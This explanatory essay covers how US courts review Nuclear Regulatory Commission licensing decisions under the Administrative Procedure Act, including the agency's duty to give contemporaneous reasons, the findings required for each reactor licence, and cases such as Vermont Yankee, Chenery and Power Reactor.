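# Judicial Review of Nuclear Safety Decisions and the Duty to Give Reasons

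## What happens when a nuclear safety decision is challenged in court?

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian uses of nuclear energy. Federal law lets people who live near a reactor, environmental groups, state governments and the companies themselves challenge the agency's decisions in court, a process called judicial review. The judges ask whether the agency kept within its powers, followed the required procedure and explained how its evidence led to its choice. They seldom decide whether a reactor is safe. Most of this law comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It would therefore apply by default to any agency that Congress empowered to approve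 or block frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

### The regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first regulator of civilian nuclear power, worked mainly on government and military uses until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act gave it the job of both promoting a private nuclear industry and regulating its safety. Members of Congress soon worried that an agency with both jobs was licensing reactors with too little openness, according to the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (Federal Register, 2026). In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC and the rest to a separate agency. The Department of Energy now handles promotion. Five commissioners head the NRC, and "the Commission" below refers to them, not to the technical staff who do most of the reviewing.

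### Rules and licences

A rule settles a question for many cases. The agency makes rules by rulemaking, which usually means publishing a proposal and inviting written comments. A licence allows one applicant to do one thing at one place. The agency decides on each licence by adjudication, the procedure for single cases. A construction permit counts as a licence for this purpose.

The best-known case in the field, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), involved both a licence and a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave the Vermont Yankee company a permit in December 1967 to build a plant at Vernon, Vermont. When the company later applied to operate it, an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, objected, and a hearing began in August 1971. The group wanted the hearing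 to cover the environmental effects of reprocessing used fuel and disposing of the waste, but the hearing board refused. In November 1972 the AEC opened a rulemaking on the same subject for all light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. One option in the proposal was a table of fixed numerical values for these effects, for use in the cost-benefit analysis for every operating licence. The group challenged both the licence and the rule in court.

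A regulator can settle an issue by rule long before anyone applies for a particular licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may certify a standard reactor design by rulemaking, and nobody can then reopen the issues it resolved when a company applies to build that design, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. For licence renewals, the agency similarly relies on a generic environmental impact statement, which studies effects common to many plants. The 2024 revision lists 80 environmental issues and resolves 59 of them for all plants, though an applicant must still disclose any new and significant information it knows of. With 94 reactors operating at the end of 2024, an opponent who disagrees with one of those 59 findings has good reason to challenge the generic study.

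### From application to decision

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both stages. Applications are arriving again after a long quiet period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) announced a permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, the first for that type of reactor in nearly 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026.

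The applicant files a safety analysis report, which describes the design and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents and sets out the features that would prevent or limit them. Once NRC staff have checked that the application is complete enough to review, they enter it on the docket. They then examine matters such as the site's geology and population, the plant's expected response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications and the emergency plans, and set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. The law requires certain written conclusions, called findings, before a licence can be issued, above all that there is "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. Alongside the safety review, the staff publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments on it and issue a final version.

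A second group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has traditionally reviewed every application to build or operate a plant. The Atomic Energy Act set it up as an independent body that reports to the Commission by letter. In November 2025, for example, the committee completed its letter on TerraPower's application to build a reactor at Kemmerer. A year later, the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's work on novel designs and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Routine applications may therefore get less of this outside scrutiny.

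Two different proceedings are called "hearings". Congress added the mandatory hearing in 1957, and the NRC must hold it on an application for a construction permit or combined licence even if nobody objects. For decades it came at the end of the process and tested whether the staff's review was adequate. Since June 2026 it has been a public meeting held near the proposed site, roughly 30 days after docketing. A facilitator runs it, the staff and the applicant give presentations, and members of the public then have up to three hours to comment, with at most five minutes per turn. The NRC argues in the Federal Register that the Act requires a hearing but does not specify its content or timing. A companion rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), removed the environmental findings that the presiding officer used to make at the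 hearing. The agency must still make the findings that a licence requires, but they no longer depend on this hearing.

A contested hearing is closer to a lawsuit. An opponent must submit a specific, supported objection, called a contention, and persuade a licensing board to admit it. The board normally consists of one lawyer and two people with technical training, and it works mostly from written evidence. Few disputes reach the evidence stage. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), citing the agency's analysis, reports that the NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year, with boards granting them in about 60% and about a third reaching that stage.

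Boards used to wait for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence. Under a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026, the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. The aim is to finish most cases in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In the most complex cases, the board has 135 days to reach its initial decision and can extend that deadline only in extraordinary circumstances.

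A contested hearing covers only the admitted contentions. The mandatory hearing used to provide a further check of the finished staff review on every other issue, but after these changes it no longer does. The NRC considers that check unnecessary because the staff already consult the Commission and the advisory committee on significant new designs. Even so, a court will more often have only the staff's own explanation of why they were satisfied.

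The losing side can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review a board's decision. The Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that the decision takes effect immediately by default, even while an appeal is pending. A company may therefore have its licence before the agency finishes its review. Courts generally wait for final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences.

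### In the court of appeals

The challenger then files a petition for review directly in a federal court of appeals, bypassing the trial courts. Three judges usually hear the case. Many of the important nuclear cases have gone to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, or D.C. Circuit. The challenger must show standing, roughly a personal stake in the outcome. The agency's lawyers defend the decision, often with industry groups on their side.

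*Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) shows the usual course of a challenge. In August 2024 the NRC published its revised generic study for licence renewals, which rated the environmental impact of severe accidents (those that badly damage a reactor's core) as "small". Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club petitioned the D.C. Circuit. The court heard argument in October 2025 and ruled for the NRC in July 2026, in an opinion by Judge Garcia.

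The judges worked from the parties' written briefs and the administrative record, which is the material that was before the agency when it decided. They heard no testimony about reactor accidents, and no expert reran the calculations. The record here included an appendix of more than 100 pages on severe accidents, the NRC's replies to public comments, and internal documents from 2014 in which NRC staff had identified gaps in their knowledge of ageing components. In a licensing case, the record also includes evaluations by the staff and the advisory committee. Opponents who want a court to consider evidence therefore need to submit it to the agency first. Similarly, the agency's lawyers cannot defend a poorly supported decision with a study done afterwards.

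If the judges find no legal fault, they deny the petition and the decision stands. If they find one, they will usually remand the decision, sending it back to the agency for more work. They may also vacate the decision, which cancels it. Remand alone leaves a licence or rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation, whereas vacatur removes it in the meantime. Garcia noted that if the court had vacated the accident ratings in the 2024 study, the NRC would have had to revisit them before relying on them again, which could have affected later licences. Judges cannot use either order to write a safety standard or issue a licence themselves.

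### Why so many of the cases concern environmental studies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. It does not dictate the decision, so an agency may go ahead despite serious harm if it has properly described that harm. Many leading nuclear cases are NEPA cases about what happens to used fuel or how likely a severe accident is, probably because the statute requires the NRC to publish a long document full of specific claims that opponents can test. Courts judge the reasoning in that document under the same APA standard that they apply to safety decisions, so these cases are good but imperfect evidence of what judges expect an agency to explain about risk. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a railway, the Supreme Court called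 for substantial deference to agencies' environmental studies, meaning that courts should give considerable weight to the agency's own judgement. The NRC has also proposed to limit its studies to effects that it has authority to regulate. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing* (Patel, 2026), the excluded effects would mostly be ones such as construction noise, dust and water quality. The NRC does have authority over radiation from accidents and waste, so its studies would probably still cover the subject of the leading cases.

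### Four kinds of complaint

A challenger may argue that the agency misread a statute. The AEC lost on this ground in 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The agency had excluded environmental issues from mandatory hearings that covered safety and security, and the D.C. Circuit held that NEPA did not allow this difference in treatment. The AEC rewrote its regulations the following year. More evidence cannot cure this kind of error, because the law does not permit what the agency did.

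A challenger may also argue that the agency skipped a procedure, but this succeeds only if some law required the procedure. In *Vermont Yankee*, the D.C. Circuit had overturned the AEC's rule on fuel and waste because it thought the rulemaking procedures inadequate, although the AEC appeared to have done everything the APA required and more. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts may not add procedures of their own, except perhaps in extremely rare circumstances. An agency that did omit a required step must normally go back and complete it, and may then reach the same decision.

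Many of the cases depend on the reasons the regulator gave for its decision. *New York v. NRC* (2012) concerned leaks from the deep pools of water that hold used fuel. The NRC had pointed out that past leaks did little harm and that it had a monitoring programme. The D.C. Circuit found this insufficient because the fuel would stay in the pools for extra years and the agency had not analysed what might happen during them. The judges did not find that the pools would leak. They sent the matter back to the NRC, which studied how leaks could start and spread, including leaks that went undetected for a long time. The same court accepted the new analysis in 2016.

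The remaining complaint is that the result itself is unreasonable because no sensible reading of the evidence supports it, however well the agency explained it. Technical agencies rarely lose on this ground alone. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the NRC's new estimates of accident risk were on average about 120 times lower than the bounding values in its 1996 study, which were set deliberately high to allow for uncertainty. The challengers did not dispute that the risk estimate would have to rise more than a hundredfold before the "small" rating came into doubt. They argued instead that the NRC had said too little about ageing parts and climate change, and so had not justified its conclusion.

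That argument combines the last two complaints. Challengers often do this, and the APA encourages it by putting both under one test. Courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which covers unreasonable choices as well as inadequately explained ones. When judges apply the test rigorously, checking whether the agency dealt with each important aspect of the problem, lawyers call it hard-look review. An agency that loses only because of its reasons can write better ones and keep its decision, but if the result itself was unreasonable, the agency needs new evidence or a different decision.

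## What must an agency write down?

The APA requires the most written explanation after a formal hearing, less for a rule, and very little for an ordinary permit. Courts have narrowed these differences because they cannot tell whether a decision was reasonable without knowing why the agency made it.

### What the statute asks for

Section 553(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, requires an agency making a rule to include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency that finds good cause to skip the comment stage must state that finding and brief reasons for it in the rule. In practice, the statement of basis and purpose is often long, and for a major safety rule it can fill hundreds of pages, because courts expect the agency to answer significant comments as well as justify its choice.

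Section 557(c) requires much more after a formal hearing. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, the decision must include findings and conclusions, with reasons, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. The parties may propose their own findings beforehand, and the record must show how the agency ruled on each.

These duties apply only if another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for reactor licences without using that phrase, so lawyers have long disputed whether section 557 applies to those licences. Section 554 also exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. A regulator that approved a product purely on its test results might therefore not have to make formal findings under the APA.

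Many applications never reach a formal hearing. For these, section 555(e) of the U.S. Code's *Ancillary matters* requires an agency that denies a written request to give prompt notice and "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial explains itself. Because the provision does not cover approvals, a company that is denied a permit can demand a short explanation, but neighbours who object to a permit cannot unless the agency also denied a written request of theirs. Other statutes may fill this gap, as the Atomic Energy Act does by requiring safety findings.

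Section 706, in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), contains the arbitrary-and-capricious test and requires courts to review the whole record. It does not mention explanations, but courts have derived an agency's duty to explain from the review that the section requires. A judge cannot decide whether an official weighed the right factors without knowing which factors the official weighed.

### A decision with no reasons

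The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Congress had barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary approved a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 acres of a 342-acre park in Memphis and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. He did not explain why no other route was feasible and prudent, or why a different design could not reduce the harm.

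When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits (sworn written statements) to show that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that it was supportable. The lower courts accepted them. The Supreme Court agreed that no statute required formal findings in this case, but held that judges still had to decide whether the Secretary had considered the relevant factors and whether he had made a clear error of judgement. It found that affidavits prepared for a lawsuit were not an adequate basis for deciding those questions.

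The Supreme Court called the affidavits "post hoc" rationalisations, meaning reasons produced after the event, and sent the case back for review on the full record that was before the Secretary when he made his decision. If the record did not reveal his reasoning, the trial judge could ask for an explanation or even make officials testify. Judges usually avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. Findings written at the time also give officials some protection, because a challenger must then make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before the officials can be questioned.

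### Why lawyers cannot supply the reasons later

The rule against later reasons is older than the APA and comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud but refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It allowed them only their purchase price plus 4% interest.

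The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found no principle in the cases that forbade these purchases. The SEC's lawyers then made the better argument that the agency's long experience of reorganisations had shown how much control managers have over the timing and terms. The Court accepted that the SEC could act on such considerations, but the SEC had not relied on them in its order. A court had to judge the order on the grounds the agency had actually used.

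Appeal courts are more forgiving of lower courts than of agencies, and will uphold a correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reason for it. Justice Frankfurter explained the difference by comparing an agency to a jury. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, and no jury has decided it, an appeal court cannot decide it instead. Congress had likewise left it to the SEC to decide what was fair to investors. If judges upheld the order on a policy ground that the SEC had never adopted, they would be making the SEC's policy for it. Stack (2007) similarly argues that the *Chenery* rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers.

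The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result. This time it explained in its own opinion that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have the temptation and the opportunity to shape it for their own gain, and that in practice nobody could prove afterwards that they had not. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order without asking whether the policy was wise. It added that an agency must state the basis of its action clearly enough that a court does not have to guess.

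Justice Jackson dissented. The Court had approved the same order it had earlier rejected, with no new evidence and no change in the law. He thought this made judicial review a "hopeless formality" for litigants. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the SEC had never faced.

### What an agency may add on remand

Courts let an agency expand on a reason it gave too briefly. In the Supreme Court case *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a group had applied to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, turned them down in a short letter. After reconsidering, he refused again, writing that he could not reach a favourable conclusion on "the need factor" and listing the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. A court of appeals found this explanation too unclear to review and ordered a full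 trial with new evidence.

The Supreme Court held that a trial was the wrong remedy. The lower court could obtain further explanation from the agency through affidavits or testimony, but it had to judge the decision on the existing record. The letters were curt, but they gave the reason for the decision, which was that the area did not need another bank. The Comptroller could explain that finding further but could not replace it. If the record did not support the finding, the court had to vacate the decision and send it back to the Comptroller.

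The affidavits in *Overton Park* failed because they were offered in place of both the record and the reasons. In *Camp*, an affidavit could help because it would only clarify a reason the agency had already given. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish clarifying a reason from adding a new one.

That question arose in the Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The only reason she gave was that the Attorney General considered the programme unlawful. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to write a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place but added that the programme was at least legally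 doubtful and that there were policy reasons for ending it.

Under Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion, an agency on remand can either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision. A new decision may rest on new reasons, but the agency must follow whatever procedures such a decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court disregarded her new reasons. It then found Duke's memorandum inadequate, partly because she had not considered ending the programme's work permits and other benefits while keeping the protection from deportation.

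Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought the *Chenery* rule stops lawyers from inventing reasons in court but does not stop the head of a department from giving reasons later, and that requiring a new decision was a useless formality. Roberts replied that the problem was when the reasons were given, no matter who gave them. Nielsen had written nine months after the decision, when three courts had already found flaws in the original explanation.

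A safety regulator will often have to make a new decision. After the 2012 ruling on fuel-pool leaks, for example, the NRC could not simply explain its earlier reasoning in more detail.

### What belongs in the record

Under section 556(e), as reproduced by Open Casebook, the record of a formal hearing consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the proceeding. The agency must base its decision only on this record, though it may take notice of an outside fact if it lets the parties respond. Section 557(d) forbids decision-makers and interested outsiders from discussing the merits with each other in private. Officials must put any forbidden letter they receive on the public record and write a memorandum of any forbidden conversation.

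The rules are looser for informal decisions, but the record must still include the evidence against the decision. The agency compiles the record itself, and courts usually let it leave out internal drafts and legal advice.

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit considered whether the record must also include contacts with the White House. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited emissions from new coal-fired power plants, and an environmental group objected to meetings the agency held after the comment period, some of them with other parts of the executive branch. The court upheld the rule. It held that the EPA did not have to record a meeting with the President and his staff, because the Clean Air Act did not require it and the evidence in the record supported the rule. The judges accepted that a President might influence such a rule in ways no court could detect.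 But they suggested that an agency might have to disclose a conversation about the outcome of an individual case, so a White House call about one company's licence is legally riskier than a call about a general safety rule.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

An agency can give a good reason, explain it well and still lose if the reason is a pretext. The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. A summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), says the Court considered this reason reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. Ross's department had gone to "great lengths" to get the Justice Department, or any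 other willing agency, to request the question, according to a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*. The Court sent the decision back to Ross's department.

The majority did not require officials to disclose every motive, and it accepted that politics often plays a part in policy. Ross lost because the only reason he gave did not appear to be genuine. On the same principle, a regulator could approve a reactor on sound safety grounds while the President was openly pressing for more nuclear power. It would risk losing in court if its files showed that officials had decided to approve the reactor first and then arranged for a safety argument they did not believe.

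Justice Alito, in a dissent quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that judges may ask whether the reasons Ross gave were "his real reasons". Other dissenters warned that the ruling would create a new way to challenge agency decisions, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Judging from the Court's reasoning, the ruling appears to leave little room for such challenges. Roberts wrote, as Courthouse News reported, that courts rarely review so extensive a record of an informal decision and should not do so often. Without such a record of internal documents, a challenger will struggle to show bad faith.

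### One decision written three ways

Suppose that a company asks an imaginary regulator for permission to test its reactor's four emergency cooling pumps every six months instead of every three. The law allows the change only if there is reasonable assurance that it will not endanger the public. A local group objects that two pumps have failed tests in the past five years, which may mean that the pumps are wearing out. The regulator could write a bare conclusion:

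> We have considered the application and the objection. We find reasonable assurance that testing the pumps every six months will not endanger the public. We approve the application.

It could add the evidence:

> We have reviewed 20 years of records, covering 320 tests of the four pumps. Two tests failed. Our staff also inspected the pumps in March and read the manufacturer's guidance. We find reasonable assurance that testing the pumps every six months will not endanger the public. We approve the application.

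Or it could explain how the evidence leads to the conclusion:

> The four pumps failed two of 320 tests in 20 years, which is one failure for every 40 years of pump service. A hidden fault lasts, on average, for half the time between tests. With a test every six months, each pump would be out of action about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% now. The plant's safety analysis allows for 1%. The objectors suggest that the recent failures show wear. Our inspectors traced both to one type of seal, which the company has since replaced in all four pumps. If a pump fails another test, the company must return to testing every three months. On these conditions we find reasonable assurance that the change will not endanger the public, and we approve it.

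The bare conclusion would probably fail because it repeats the legal standard without showing a judge how the regulator assessed the two failures. After a formal hearing, it would plainly breach section 557(c). In an informal case, the judge might search the record or ask for an explanation, as *Overton Park* allows, but could well send the decision back to the regulator.

The second version has a similar weakness, because the same facts could equally introduce a refusal. Two failures in 320 tests may be few or many, depending on how reliable the pumps need to be. A court might still uphold this version if a staff report in the record contained the missing calculation and the regulator had clearly relied on it, since courts tolerate some lack of clarity when they can follow the agency's reasoning. The regulator's lawyers could not produce the calculation for the first time in court.

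The third version would probably survive review. A teaching page from LSU Law describes the task after a formal hearing as matching the factors in the statute with the facts in the record. This version does so step by step, and it also answers the objection. It could still be wrong, because the 0.6% figure is for one pump at a time, and a common defect could disable all four together. If the group had submitted evidence of such a defect and the regulator had ignored it, the group might still win.

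### What the reasons are for

Roberts argued in *Regents* that reasons given at the time of a decision let the public respond promptly, give people more confidence that the agency did not make them up for the lawsuit, and spare courts and challengers from "a moving target". In the census case, as quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, the majority wanted "genuine justifications" that courts and the public could scrutinise. Having to write out each step may also help officials notice a weak one before they decide, though this is harder to test.

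The main objection to the rule goes back to Justice Black's dissent in the 1943 *Chenery* case. He thought the SEC's reasons were already clear and that more words would add nothing. He feared that demands for detailed findings would trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae" and let judges interfere in policy while appearing only to check the paperwork. Critics today make a similar complaint about defensive writing. Staff who expect a lawsuit try to answer every conceivable objection, which makes the reasons that mattered hard to find. Researchers disagree about how much this slows agencies down.

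*Chenery* supports Black, since the SEC rewrote its opinion and kept its result, but some later cases ended differently. The Department of Transportation eventually refused to approve the Memphis route, and the highway never crossed the park. The Trump administration ran out of time to add the citizenship question to the 2020 census. Soon after *Regents*, Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the *Chenery* rule would restrain a determined administration, but the Trump administration left office in January 2021 without ending the immigration programme. In the census and immigration cases, delay probably mattered more than any improvement in the reasoning. Requiring a safety regulator to rewrite its reasons will also cause delay, and whether that protects the public depends on whether the court has delayed a dangerous licence or a useful safety rule.

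## What must the regulator find before it licenses a reactor?

The Atomic Energy Act requires a reactor to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". NRC regulations break that standard into narrower findings, which vary with the kind of licence. If the agency omits a required finding, or makes one that its record does not support, opponents can challenge that specific error in court.

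### The list for each licence

The table summarises the regulations on construction permits (section 50.35, as reproduced by FindLaw), operating licences (eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*) and renewals (eCFR's *Standards for issuance of a renewed license*).

| Licence | What the NRC must find |
|---|---|
| Construction permit | The applicant has described the design and its main safety features. Any missing details can reasonably wait for the final safety analysis report. A research programme will address any safety features that still need development. There is reasonable assurance that this work will answer the open safety questions before construction is due to end, and that the company can build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk". |
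| Operating licence | The company has substantially finished the plant as the permit describes. The plant will operate as the application and the rules require. There is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and will comply with the rules. The company is technically and financially qualified and has met the rules on accident insurance. The licence will not harm national security or public health. |
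| Renewal | The company has identified what it must do about ageing parts, and has done it or will do it, so that there is reasonable assurance that the plant will keep to its existing safety requirements. The NRC has met its environmental duties and dealt with any request to waive a rule. |

The findings for a construction permit are largely predictions. A company may start building while research on a safety feature continues, and the permit does not approve any design feature unless the company asks for that approval. The findings for an operating licence concern a plant that exists.

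The safety review for licence renewal is narrower than the one for initial licensing. The NRC takes the plant's existing requirements as adequate and asks whether ageing will stop the plant from meeting them. If the review shows that a plant may not be complying today, the company must fix the problem under its current licence. NRC's *Matters not subject to a renewal review* excludes that repair from the renewal decision. The accident ratings in *Beyond Nuclear* were part of the environmental review for renewal.

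Most of the reasoning is in the safety evaluation report, which NRC staff write. The licence states the findings in almost the words of the regulation, without explanation, so a judge who wants the reasons has to read the staff's report. In a contested case, the licensing board writes an initial decision on the disputed matters. Under the operating-licence rule, a company can ask to start low-power tests, at no more than 1% of full power, before a hearing ends. The board then makes the findings on disputed matters, and the director of the NRC's reactor office makes the rest.

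### A safety finding that could wait

The difference between the first two lists goes back to the first contested licence under the 1954 Act. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Supreme Court later described the advisory committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about safety. The AEC issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. The controversy helped persuade Congress to make hearings mandatory the following year.

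Three trade unions opposed the permit. After seven months of hearings, the AEC kept it in force. In Finding 22, the AEC found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It said it would require more before allowing operation. It conceded that nobody had yet positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to settle this before the plant was due to start.

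The unions argued that the AEC had to make its full safety finding before construction began, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice Brennan reasoned that the Act clearly required a finding of adequate protection before a reactor operated, but did not specify what the AEC had to find before a company built one. The AEC's regulation required a more tentative finding at that stage. Brennan thought this sensible because reactor technology was changing quickly and construction itself might solve some of the safety problems. The AEC had also described the practice several times to its congressional oversight committee, which had never suggested changing it.

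Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same fear in 1954. He withdrew an amendment on the subject after the senator managing the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Douglas took this to mean that the safety finding had to come first. Brennan thought the two senators had been discussing notice and hearings.

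Brennan answered the worry about momentum by saying that the law barred the AEC from considering the company's investment, and that the Court could not assume the agency would exceed its powers. He also listed the safeguards still to come: a full hazards report, a public report from the advisory committee, a hearing, the safety finding and judicial review. Congress weakened one of these safeguards in 1962 by limiting the mandatory hearing to construction permits, so a hearing on whether a finished plant may operate now depends on someone asking for it.

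Under the legal bar, a court can strike down a licence that cites the money already spent, but it cannot reliably detect officials' unstated reluctance to waste that money. The AEC licensed the Lake Erie plant, known as Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose metal plate there blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident is weak evidence for Douglas, because the plate was added to the design too late for a full safety finding in 1956 to have covered it.

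### How safe, and how sure?

"Adequate protection" describes how safe a plant must be, and "reasonable assurance" describes how confident the NRC must be that the plant meets that level. Adequate protection, which the agency also calls "no undue risk", allows some risk. Neither standard is defined by a number. In a 2009 decision on renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the Commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence or any other percentage. It described reasonable assurance as a matter of technical judgement and compliance with its rules.

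The NRC judges a reactor's safety mainly by whether it meets those rules. When opponents challenged the operating licence of the Maine Yankee plant, they argued that the agency had to decide separately whether the plant was safe and whether it met the regulations. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, according to ELR's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975). The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its rules provides adequate protection, unless new information shows otherwise. An opponent therefore usually needs evidence that the plant breaks a rule, or new evidence that the rules are not enough.

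### Why cost may not enter

The NRC sometimes orders changes to plants it has already licensed, a practice it calls backfitting. Under a 1985 rule, it would order a change only if the change substantially improved safety and the improvement justified the cost, with exceptions for changes needed to prevent undue risk. The NRC interpreted those exceptions narrowly in its published explanation and its court brief. It would consider cost when deciding whether to tighten the existing safety standard, but not when enforcing it.

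The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when it ordered these changes. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Mikva accepted part of this argument. He found two levels of protection in the Act. Section 182(a) requires adequate protection, and the NRC must ignore cost when it defines that standard and when it applies it to a plant. Section 161 lets the agency demand further safety measures, and it may weigh the costs of those measures against their benefits.

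Mikva relied partly on the wording of section 182(a), which mentions health and safety but not cost. Congress knew how to ask for cost-benefit analysis, since it had done so in a 1936 flood-control law. He also cited *Power Reactor*, though he admitted that the case dealt only with money a company had already spent. The AEC itself had rejected cost-benefit balancing in 1973, when it wrote that a particular plant "is no safer because it is needed". The court could have read the 1985 rule lawfully, but it vacated the whole rule because it found the wording so vague. Judge Williams agreed that the NRC should clarify its rule, but he declined to join the long discussion of section 182(a) because he saw no dispute between the parties over what it required.

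The NRC's 1988 version of the rule stated that the agency would not consider cost in defining or enforcing adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, asking for objective criteria to separate necessary measures from optional ones. It feared that without them the NRC could still let cost influence where it drew the line. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989). Congress had not defined adequate protection or told the NRC to define it, and the court thought engineers could reasonably judge it case by case as technology changed. Opponents could still challenge particular uses of the rule.

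The group's fear was reasonable, because an agency that wants to avoid requiring an expensive repair can classify it as optional. But under the rule, the NRC can reject a safety measure because of its cost only if it states in writing that the plant already provides adequate protection without it, and an opponent can test that claim against the record.

### Environmental findings after Calvert Cliffs

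After NEPA took effect in 1970, the AEC had its staff study each plant's environmental effects, but its hearing boards had to consider those effects only if a party raised them. The D.C. Circuit rejected this arrangement in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and settle only the disputes that others brought to it. He thought it unrealistic to expect every case to have an opponent with enough information, energy and money.

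In July 1972 the AEC responded by listing what the presiding officer at a mandatory hearing had to decide, even when nobody objected. The officer had to determine whether the agency had complied with NEPA and whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. The officer also had to weigh the conflicting factors independently and decide, after comparing costs, benefits and alternatives, whether the agency should issue the permit. Someone other than the staff therefore had to put an environmental judgement in writing.

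In 2007 the NRC removed part of this scheme, a list of safety and environmental findings, from its hearing rules to gain flexibility, but it left similar environmental provisions elsewhere in its regulations. For the next 19 years its rules prescribed environmental findings for an uncontested hearing but no safety findings, roughly the reverse of the imbalance Wright had criticised.

### The rule of April 2026

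In a short teleconference on 13 April, all five NRC commissioners voted without comment to delete the remaining environmental findings (transcript in NRC, *Affirmation Session*, 2026). The NRC published the rule two days later. It did not invite public comments because it considered the change procedural, and the APA does not require agencies to invite comments on procedural rules.

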